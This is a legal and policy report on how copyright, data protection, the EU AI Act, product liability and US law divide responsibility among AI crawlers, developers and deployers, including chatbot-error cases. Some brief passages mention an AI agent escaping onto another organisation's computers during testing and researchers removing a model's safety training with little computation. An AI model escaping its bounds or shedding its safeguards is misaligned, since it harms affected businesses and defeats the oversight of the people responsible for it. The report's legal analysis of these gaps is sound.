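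If Anthropic had trained a model on two authors' books, buying the first and pirating the second, only the second author would therefore have a claim under Alsup's ruling, although "the AI was trained on my book" would be true for both. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of pirated books in the case at more than seven million. The case settled for $1.5 billion, so no appeal court has ruled on Alsup's distinction in that case. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same district, doubted in a case against Meta that training would usually be fair use.

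Much of the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI in Britain depended on where the copying happened. Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette that Getty withdrew its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Its remaining copyright claim was that the finished model was itself an infringing copy. The High Court rejected this in November 2025 because the model's parameters did not amount to copies of the pictures, according to Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

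Getty won on some older outputs that infringed its trade marks, and Mills notes that model providers cannot pass this liability on to users. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the copyright point to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The appeal can't settle whether the training was lawful, because Getty dropped the training claim.

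A week after the High Court's judgment, the Munich Regional Court came to a different conclusion about what a model contains. GEMA, the German society that collects music royalties, had sued two OpenAI companies over nine song lyrics. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court used the Hamburg judges' scheme to divide the events into three phases.

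The first phase is the preparation of training material. The court thought the general data-mining exception covered copies from this phase, but GEMA had not sued over them. In the second phase, the developer trains the model. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the words of a given song were, and it had produced clearly recognisable lyrics. The judges concluded that the model had memorised them, and that parameters from which anyone can retrieve a text contain a copy of it, much as a compressed MP3 file contains a copy of a song. They held that the exception did not cover this copy because the analysis did not require it.

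In the third phase, people use the model. OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the answers, and submitted a riddle of 13 questions whose combined answers reproduced lines from two of the songs. The court accepted that a user who steers a chatbot so closely can become responsible. When the questions were simple, however, the companies that ran the chatbot remained responsible. They had chosen the training data and trained the model, so they could not shift the blame to the user.

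The British and German judgments are hard to reconcile fully, though the evidence differed. GEMA could show lyrics coming out of the model, while the High Court found that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's pictures. *KI-Urteil* (2026), from the music site laut.de, reported in July that OpenAI's appeal was still pending. The same article covers GEMA's victory over the music generator Suno, which is not final either. In that case, LG München I (2026), the same Munich court, prohibited Suno from copying the songs in the United States to train a music model or having others copy them, so Suno could not avoid the order by hiring someone else to collect the music.

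The EU's highest court may soon give national judges firmer guidance. On 3 November 2026 its Advocate General, Maciej Szpunar, delivered an opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. He considered the questions about training inadmissible, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) explains that he also said the general exception usually covers training, but that developers may not collect from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries. He saw tighter limits when a chatbot fetches and retells news articles live. The opinion does not bind the court, but the court often follows such advice.

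### EU duties on training data

The EU's AI Act adds two duties on training data for providers of general-purpose AI models, which the Commission takes to include large image generators. The first, in Article 53(1)(c), requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting machine-readable opt-outs. The law firm Bird & Bird argued that this put opt-outs "front and center" for model developers. According to the recitals, which explain the act but aren't binding, the policy should apply wherever the training takes place. If so, a developer could not rely on the location of training the way Stability AI did against Getty.

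Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content used for training. Under the European Commission's template of July 2025, the provider names the large public datasets it used and describes the private ones in general terms. It also lists the most heavily scraped web domains, normally the top 10 per cent by amount of content. An artist could learn from the summary that a developer used LAION-5B, but usually not whether it used a particular picture. The requirement also applies to models that developers release openly.

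Neither duty applies to an organisation that only crawls or curates data. Common Crawl and LAION don't become providers by publishing data, though LAION has also trained models and could be a provider of those. The crawling commitments in the Commission's voluntary code of practice cover crawlers that a developer runs or that others run on its behalf. Common Crawl has run its crawler for its own purposes since before such models had a market.

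Data protection law applies further up the chain. Web pages and photographs contain names, faces and details of people's lives, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to whoever decides why and how to process such data. In the *Google Spain* case of 2014, the Court of Justice treated a search engine as responsible for the personal data it collected from other people's websites, although those sites had published it. By the same logic, a curator isn't exempt just because the data was public.

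An organisation that scrapes personal data needs a legal basis. This is usually a "legitimate interest", which it must pursue by means no more intrusive than necessary and weigh against the rights of the people concerned. It must tell those people about the processing, or publish the information if contacting them would take disproportionate effort. It must also consider objections and requests for deletion. If it deletes something, it must inform everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A curator that lets anyone download a dataset anonymously often can't inform the recipients.

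| Duty under EU law | Crawler that trains no model | Curator that trains no model | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission or an exception for copies made in the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | No | No | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | No | No | Yes |
| Data protection for scraped personal data | Yes, if the GDPR applies to it | Yes, if the GDPR applies to it | Yes, if the GDPR applies to it |

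LAION is a German association, so the GDPR applies to it, though the rules for research are more lenient. Common Crawl is American, so the GDPR would apply to it only if it offered services to people in the EU or monitored their behaviour. It is arguable whether copying their web pages in bulk counts as monitoring.

In a December 2024 opinion, Europe's data protection authorities also tried to connect the stages by advising companies that deploy another developer's model to make an appropriate check of whether that developer had processed personal data unlawfully. But few deployers can find out how the developer handled the data.

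### Too obscure to blame, or free of duties?

Naming crawlers and curators made a difference for the illegal images, where every party already had strong reasons to act and needed only somebody to look. It changed much less over copyright, which suggests that being unnamed was not the main reason they escaped responsibility there. Kneschke identified LAION, sued it, and lost twice because the judges thought an exception allowed what it had done. Baack, the Atlantic and several publishers have all named Common Crawl, and it still has no duty under the AI Act to publish a summary or a copyright policy.

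The law is therefore the better explanation for why copyright suits target developers, but money matters too. A non-profit that gives its data away can't pay $1.5 billion. A lawyer who knew every party in the chain would probably still sue the developer, because it made its own copies and earned money from the model.

The public summaries of training data that developers publish under the AI Act may show how much naming datasets can achieve without new duties. More artists and publishers will see which datasets are behind each product. If curators receive many more complaints and deletion requests as a result, and respond to them, obscurity was protecting them more than the copyright cases suggest.

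There is a good case for requiring curators to check their data. A single search of LAION-5B for known abuse images before its release would have protected everyone who used it later, whereas developers who filtered the data themselves each had to repeat the work. But Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. Outsiders can't do the same with data that a company assembles in private, and a duty that applied only to public datasets would give organisations a reason to stop publishing them.

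## How do liability and AI laws divide duties along the chain?

Rules on training data do little for someone harmed by a finished product, who needs to know which company must pay. That company will want to know whether it can recover the money from a supplier. Regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, sets duties for companies and lets authorities fine them, but victims receive none of the fines. Liability law makes companies compensate the people they harm. A company can comply with regulation and still owe a great deal in compensation.

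### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment, border control or law enforcement. Most AI systems are not subject to these duties. In its FAQ, the European Commission repeats an estimate from the drafting stage that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements.

The provider of a high-risk system, which puts it on the market under its own name, has most of the duties. It must manage the risks, check the quality of the data, make sure the system keeps logs, design it so that people can oversee it, register it in an EU database and write instructions for deployers. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and tell the provider about serious problems. It must also inform people when the system helps to make decisions about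 them. Because the provider writes the instructions, it influences what counts as a mistake by the deployer. For example, the provider of a hiring system can easily add an instruction to review every rejection by hand, and an employer that ignores it is in breach.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Technical standards were late, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties will cover systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could avoid the duties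 for years.

The European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the act's text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways a downstream firm can take over the provider's role. The first is putting its own name on a high-risk system, though the firm can agree by contract that the original provider will still do the work. The second is substantially modifying such a system, which roughly means making a change that the provider had not planned for and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. The third is giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants could become a provider this way without writing any software.

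The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but must help its successor by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and allowing access for testing. The July amendments spelled out this help and made refusing to provide it punishable by a fine.

However, the original provider owes no such help if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes draft Commission guidance under which a provider of general tools can also keep its own product out of the high-risk category if it consistently excludes high-risk uses in its documents, marketing and contracts. An employer that ranks applicants with the chatbot anyway would have all of a provider's duties but no right under this rule to the information it needs to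 fulfil them. Making a company support a use it had forbidden would be unreasonable, but a ban is easy to write, and a supplier may earn money from customers it suspects of ignoring it.

A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and assistance the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The act doesn't make clear how this rule applies to a supplier that had banned that use of its component.

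It will also be hard to tell when a modification is substantial, because AI systems change so often. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on modifications and on responsibilities along the chain.

### A third of the computing power

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Besides meeting the training-data duties, providers must give firms that build on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and can't do. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk.

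Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a fine-tuner would become a provider by using more than 2 × 10²⁴. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the act's threshold for systemic risk (10²⁵ operations), or a third of 10²³ for less powerful models. A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for the modification.

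The computation threshold is easy to apply and spares small firms from documenting a model they didn't train. But the amount of computation used to change a model doesn't measure how much the change matters. Researchers have removed a model's safety training with a handful of examples and very little computation. Someone who did this would be far below the threshold and would not count as the modified model's provider under the act.

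### Products that cause injury

Neither set of duties gives an injured person compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability does, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or first put into service after 8 December 2026. Rules from 1985 continue to cover older products. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the date as "after 9 December", a drafting error in the directive that would have left products launched on 9 December itself covered by neither set of rules. The EU corrected the text in May 2026.

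The directive expressly treats software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's recitals count AI developers as manufacturers. Liability is strict, and a product counts as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

Suppose an app that checks photographs of moles misses a tumour because of a fault in a model that the app's maker licensed from another company. The patient can claim the whole loss from the app's maker or from the model's developer, which is liable as the maker of a defective component. Neither company owes less because someone else contributed to the loss, though a court may reduce the award if the patient was also at fault. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law, a step called recourse.

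Victims may have trouble finding the companies, especially those outside the EU. For those, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU is liable too, and if there is neither, the warehouse and delivery firm may be. If victims can't identify any of these, they can ask the shop or other distributor for a name. A distributor that doesn't name a liable company in the EU or its own supplier within a month becomes liable itself. This gives businesses at the end of the chain a financial reason to know who is above them, which few AI laws do.

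The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, so breaches of the AI Act may help claimants. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Companies can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

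A company can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. A developer might use this defence when a model's unforeseen behaviour causes harm, and Matthias's responsibility gap could then reappear. Member states may remove the defence in certain circumstances. A company can't avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from its own software update or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

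The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless it is used only for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work at all. Companies can't claim compensation under it. Of the four losses that Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors judged, only the dieter's kidney damage clearly qualifies. The novelist's cancelled contract and the neighbour's business records don't qualify, nor would an artist's lost income or a job refused because of discrimination.

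The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It therefore doesn't cover a volunteer who publishes a model, but it may cover a company that gives one away to attract customers to its paid services. An app maker that builds a volunteer's model into its product remains liable for the result and has nobody to seek recourse from under the directive. The status of training datasets is less certain. A "component" can be intangible, but according to the recitals information is not a product, so it would probably be hard to bring a claim against a dataset's curator.

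### The missing directive and the research exemption

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of the losses that product liability leaves out. It covered fault-based claims, including claims by companies and claims against deployers. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's breach of duty caused the AI system's harmful output, although the victim would still have had to establish the breach. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

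The agent incidents of summer 2026 revived the argument. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute named Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among the members of the European Parliament who see gaps in the law, because it does not fully protect the public or European businesses when large companies' experiments cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has maintained that the AI Act can deal with autonomous agents.

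Whether she is right about tests depends partly on an exemption in the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya quotes. The act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that accidentally escapes to another organisation's computers may be in the real world, but it fits this exception poorly, because the act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data on a system's intended purpose. A better argument for applying the act is that a company that already uses a model in its own business has put it into service, which ends the exemption. That argument depends on facts about each model that outsiders may not know.

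The exemption would not free the company from other laws, and a hacked business could still sue under national negligence rules. But the business would have to prove fault, and the company that ran the test would hold most of the evidence. Product liability law wouldn't help, since the claimant is a business and the developer may never have put that model on the market. The MEPs are therefore right that there is a gap for this kind of harm, whatever courts decide about the exemption.

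### Colorado: each pays for its own fault

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* became law in May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaced a 2024 act that never took effect. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, legislators dropped the earlier act's general duty of care and annual impact assessments after critics said these requirements would stifle innovation.

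The new law covers automated technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers must tell deployers about intended uses, known limitations, important updates and, as far as they know them, the categories of training data. Deployers must tell people that they use the technology. If a decision harms someone's interests, the deployer must explain within 30 days what part the technology played and how to request more information. That information includes the product's name, version and developer, so a rejected applicant can learn who is one step up the chain from the deployer. The version number matters because, as Facchini found, an audit of one version may not be accurate for the next.

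If a court finds unlawful discrimination under state law, it must divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law doesn't create joint and several liability beyond what already exists. It also doesn't let a court assign a share of fault to the claimant unless existing law does, which limits the blame leakage that Nguyen and colleagues measured. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the product in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed or agreed to.

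Colorado's law gives individuals no new right to sue, so victims have to rely on existing anti-discrimination law. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and documentation duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be corrected, the company gets 60 days to correct it before facing enforcement, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

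### Claims against suppliers in American courts

American claimants have also used older law to sue companies further up the chain. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said that employers using Workday's recruitment software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let his discrimination claims against Workday proceed because the employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to it. Federal employment law covers an employer's agents, and the judge distinguished software that recommends and rejects candidates from software that only applies the employer's own criteria.

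PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) says that, under the theory, Workday's "AI screening tool functioned as an agent" of the employers. This again treats the software as the actor, but an agent in this legal sense is a person or organisation that acts on another's behalf, and the defendant was Workday the company. The ruling allowed the case to continue but didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

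In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that the service was dangerously designed and that Google had supplied technology for it. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google, a supplier further from the public, as a maker of component parts.

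Under a widely followed American rule, a supplier of a sound component usually isn't liable for what others build with it. It may be liable if the component is defective, or if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into a product and the integration made the product defective. Garcia had alleged that Google helped integrate its models. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case established only that such a claim can survive an early challenge.

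Under the component rule, a model developer that helps a customer build a safer product may increase its own exposure to liability, while one that only sells access can say it took no part. Article 25 of the EU AI Act creates the opposite incentive by fining some suppliers that don't help.

Congress has passed no general law on liability for AI. Two Senate bills from 2025 would divide liability differently. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A deployer that substantially changed or deliberately misused a system would be liable as a developer. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain technical information. Both bills lapse in January 2027, when the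 new Congress begins. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy, which makes the future of laws like Colorado's less certain.

### How contracts move the cost again

A court's decision about who pays the victim may not settle who finally bears the cost, because companies also divide losses among themselves by contract. In a disclaimer, the supplier denies having promised anything about quality. A cap limits how much the customer can recover from the supplier. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover another's losses.

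Suppose a clinic pays €12,000 a year for a diagnostic service, under a contract that caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. The supplier's software makes an error that the clinic should have caught, and a court orders the clinic to pay the patient €200,000 for negligence. Even though the error came entirely from the software, the clinic recovers only €12,000 from the supplier if the cap is valid, and bears the other €188,000. If the clinic had also agreed to indemnify the supplier, it would have to reimburse the supplier for any successful claim the patient brought against the supplier.

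Terms like these bind only the companies that agree to them and "do not bind consumers or regulators", according to lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz quoted by PYMNTS. The European Union's product liability directive forbids companies to limit their liability to an injured person by contract. It mostly leaves recourse between companies to national law, but it stops a manufacturer from recovering from a small software supplier if the manufacturer waived that right in their contract. This helps a start-up sell to a large manufacturer without risking bankruptcy.

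Nguyen and colleagues leave the division of liability between developer and deployer to contracts because they think both are probably corporations able to negotiate. This works for a bank buying from Microsoft, but hardly for a restaurant that must accept a supplier's standard terms. Perhaps for this reason, Colorado's law voids clauses that make one company cover damages for another's own acts or omissions in discrimination cases. A developer that met its documentation duties can still rely on such a clause if the customer used the product in a way the developer had not intended or agreed to. Companies may also insure themselves.

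| Rule | Who answers | Can it pass the cost on? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider or deployer, to the authorities | Partly, if a contract and national law allow it |
| EU product liability | Any liable company, for the victim's whole loss | Yes, by recourse, but a small software supplier's contract may exclude it |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Developer and deployer, each according to its fault | Usually not by indemnity for its own discrimination |
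| Agent theory (*Mobley*) | Employer, and possibly the vendor | By contract, where state law allows |
| Component theory (*Garcia*) | Product maker, and possibly the supplier of a part | By contract or a claim for contribution |

### One rejected applicant

Suppose a developer trains a general language model, and an American vendor uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. An employer buys the tool and decides to interview only the top tenth. The employer rejects a 58-year-old applicant, and evidence later shows that the tool ranked older people lower than equally qualified younger ones.

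In the EU, the vendor would count as the provider from December 2027 even though it is American, because the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to providers wherever they are based. The vendor would have to test the tool for bias and explain its limits, and the employer would have to oversee the tool and tell applicants about it. The model's developer would have to give the vendor documentation. If the employer resold the tool under its own name or substantially changed it, the employer would take over the vendor's duties.

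None of this would compensate the applicant. Product liability wouldn't either, unless the rejection caused a medically recognised illness. She would most likely sue the employer under national laws against age discrimination. Once she presented facts suggesting discrimination, the employer would have to prove that there had been none. If it lost, it could try to recover its losses from the vendor, subject to their contract.

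Data protection law may give her a second route. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company producing a score itself makes an automated decision if others rely heavily on the score. The court rejected the German credit agency SCHUFA's argument that only its customers made decisions about people. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring vendor. The GDPR also lets a person recover full compensation from any one of the organisations responsible for the same unlawful processing, so she might not have to work out their shares.

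Under Colorado's law, the employer is the deployer and the vendor is the developer. The company that trained the model would probably not be covered if it neither marketed the model for hiring nor knew that the vendor had built it into a hiring tool. Suppose a court awards the applicant $100,000 and puts 70 per cent of the fault on the employer, for its cut-off and lack of checks, and 30 per cent on the vendor. If each owes only its own share and the vendor is bankrupt, she collects $70,000. Even if the vendor were solvent, the employer couldn't use an indemnity to recover its $70,000. If the employer had instead used the tool to set salaries, which the vendor had never intended, the vendor would owe nothing under this law.

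Setting each company's percentage of fault is hard because the ranking and the cut-off may discriminate only in combination, as in the hiring chain that Sharma and Molamohammadi described. Colorado requires both companies to keep records for three years, which may show what each knew and changed. But records can't fully determine how to divide a harm that neither company would have caused alone.

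### Upstream, downstream or jointly?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When thousands of firms use a faulty model, that is often the developer, which can fix the model once, while each customer would have to find and work around the fault separately. The developer is also more likely to be able to pay.

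The objection is that developers don't choose how their models are used. Reed and colleagues point out that developers understand their models' limitations and known failures, but don't know what customers will do with them. A developer liable for everything might ban risky uses or refuse to sell to hospitals, even where its model would do more good than harm. Open models make liability harder to assign, since thousands of people can copy and change them. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) reports a proposal by three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, to treat AI somewhat as medieval English law treated dogs and wild animals. They compare low-risk open models, which no single organisation controls, to wild foxes, which people tolerated. Someone who shared a malicious model or was extremely careless could still be liable.

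The same proposal supports putting liability downstream when a system has a clear owner. New York City's chatbot MyCity wrongly told businesses that they could take a share of their workers' tips. The proposal compares the chatbot to a Pomeranian, a small dog whose owner answers for what it does. The city chose to offer legal advice by chatbot, knew who would rely on it and could have withdrawn it. Citizens also knew whom to complain to, which they often don't when a supplier is at fault.

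But a deployer can rarely repair a model, and Reed and colleagues note that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. If deployers bear all the liability, developers have less reason to correct faults, and victims of a bankrupt deployer get nothing. The deployer is then a company in much the same position as the human operators who absorb the blame in Elish's moral crumple zones.

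Joint liability spares the victim from having to determine each company's share of the fault. The companies have better access to the evidence and can argue about that afterwards. Joint liability also gives a supplier a reason to check whether its customers are competent and insured. However, a company can have to pay far more than its share. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, one defendant has 1 per cent of the fault and much more money than the defendant with 98 per cent. The victim may choose to collect $99,000 of a $100,000 loss from the richer one alone. Large suppliers might respond by refusing to deal with small firms or charging them more.

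Proportionate liability doesn't remove that unfairness, because when one company can't pay, somebody still has to bear its share. The victim usually had less chance than the other companies to choose a solvent partner or prevent the harm. The case for joint liability is strongest where the victim had no say in the product and can't see the chain, as with a patient or a job applicant. It is weaker when the claimant is a large business that negotiated its own contract. An exception for suppliers with very small shares would reduce the worst unfairness, but courts would then have to estimate the shares after all.

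Evidence on how these rules work will take years to arrive. The EU's directive requires the Commission to set up a public database of final appeal judgments and to review the law by December 2030. Starting in 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each January how many enforcement actions the office has brought against developers and how many against deployers.

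## Can a company defend itself by saying that the AI did it?

The rules described so far divide liability among people and organisations. A company might try to avoid liability under all of them by arguing that its AI acted by itself, so nobody at the company did anything wrong. Courts have rarely heard this defence in a pure form, and it has apparently never succeeded. Companies more often blame a supplier, a customer or the websites their AI drew on, and this sometimes works.

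### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. The airline's chatbot wrongly replied that people who had already travelled could still apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, and linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid the full price and applied within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not refund the difference.

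In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He found this remarkable and replied that the chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website".

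Later accounts often present the first phrase as the airline's own words, including *AI and Liability* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, and *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI defences. According to the decision, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and never explained why. Taken literally, that argument would also have excused it for a mistake by a human in its call centre. The best-known example of the defence is therefore partly Rivers's reconstruction of what the airline meant.

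Rivers treated the case as ordinary negligence. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on it. Air Canada said that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He didn't need to know who had built the chatbot, and the airline gave no information about it.

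### A clinic that blamed its chatbot's autonomy

A German cosmetic clinic made the argument more fully. Its managing directors are doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 the chatbot on the clinic's website wrongly answered that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it also gave them two specialist titles that don't exist. A consumer association sued.

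According to the judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, so its answers did not come from any human decision. The clinic also said that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data, missing safeguards or some combination had caused the error. It said that a contractor had built the chatbot using only the clinic's own texts, which contained no false titles. It also argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes.

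In May 2026 the court rejected all of this. After the association's warning letter, the clinic had the chatbot's instructions changed and a filter added to block the German word for a medical specialist. The judges took the ease of this fix as proof that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot. They compared it with software that assembles contracts from a customer's answers. The company chooses to offer that software, though nobody there decides what each contract contains, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated the documents as the company's own commercial conduct.

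The judges also held that the chatbot was not a third party, so the clinic could not rely on the more lenient rules for companies whose customers break the law. The clinic would have lost even under those rules, because it should have expected patients to ask about the doctors' qualifications. It was also responsible for its contractor. The court left open whether the result would change if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

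The clinic must stop making the claims or risk a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Hamm and Air Canada decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website.

The repair shows that the clinic could prevent this error once it knew about it, and the error was easy to foresee. The same argument would be weaker for a mistake that no careful tester would have thought to look for.

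### Google's search summaries

In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. Google responded with an "AI overview", a summary its software writes from web pages. The overview described the shop as known for dubious business practices and linked the publisher to unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher. The publisher and its subsidiary complained in early February. Three weeks later, Google asked them for more information.

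On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted most of the injunction the plaintiffs wanted. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law separates those who cause an infringement directly from those who contribute to it. Courts have long treated search engines as contributors, which have to act only after someone tells them about an obvious violation.

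The Munich judges decided that Google had caused this infringement directly. The AI overview was a newly worded summary of the search results, and it included claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google had introduced the AI, and nobody else could influence its algorithms. Google could also have checked the overview against its sources. The judges thought that the search engine cases did not apply, because people can use the internet well without AI overviews.

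The court was also concerned that the publishers might have nobody to sue. The linked websites had not made the false claims, and if Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could ignore any falsehood that took some effort to check.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that newspapers are liable for misleading headlines even if the article corrects them. They added that the overview would be of little use if everybody had to check it.

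Schneier quotes the court's remark that the overviews are "above all an expression of Google's business activities" as part of the reason for holding Google liable. In the judgment, the remark comes later, when the judges weigh the publishers' reputation against Google's freedom of expression. German law protects opinions strongly, but an algorithm produced this opinion, and it did not express anyone's conviction. The judges therefore saw the overview mainly as business and gave Google's freedom of expression less weight. The lack of a human author, which the clinic in Hamm had offered as an excuse, counted against Google in Munich.

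Schneier explains the ruling using the distinction between carriers and publishers. A phone company carries whatever its customers say and isn't liable for it, while a newspaper chooses its words and is liable for them. Internet companies have long claimed whichever status suited them. In the United States, Section 230 of a 1996 law protects them from liability for information that others provide. Schneier thinks AI overviews are a much clearer case of publishing than social media feeds, because Google's software rewrites other people's words, as a newspaper does. He also worries that companies would have a reason to replace staff with AI if they were liable for mistakes made by staff but not for the same mistakes made by AI.

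The comparison fits the Munich case well, because no website had published the claims, but it fits less well when an overview accurately repeats a falsehood from a page it links to. Schneier also estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10 per cent and five trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true figure is probably lower.

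The ruling is narrower than some coverage suggested. It is a preliminary injunction, which under German law does not require the defendant to be at fault, and it awards no damages. *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that Google said the decision was not final and that its overviews reflect information already on the web. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that the company was set to appeal. No result of an appeal seems to be public.

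Four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court took a different view. Grunecker, a law firm that favours the Berlin approach, reports in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that the court rejected trade mark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. The judges thought users understand such text as a summary of other people's websites, and that the operator only provides the technical framework. Vetrugno describes the German courts as converging on liability and cites further rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg, but he doesn't mention the Berlin ruling.

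The Berlin decision is the closest any known case has come to accepting the defence. But the judges traced the content to the websites, and so to people, rather than treating the AI as an independent actor.

### California's ban on the defence

California barred this defence in 2025 with AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording covers fine-tuners and deployers as well as the original developer.

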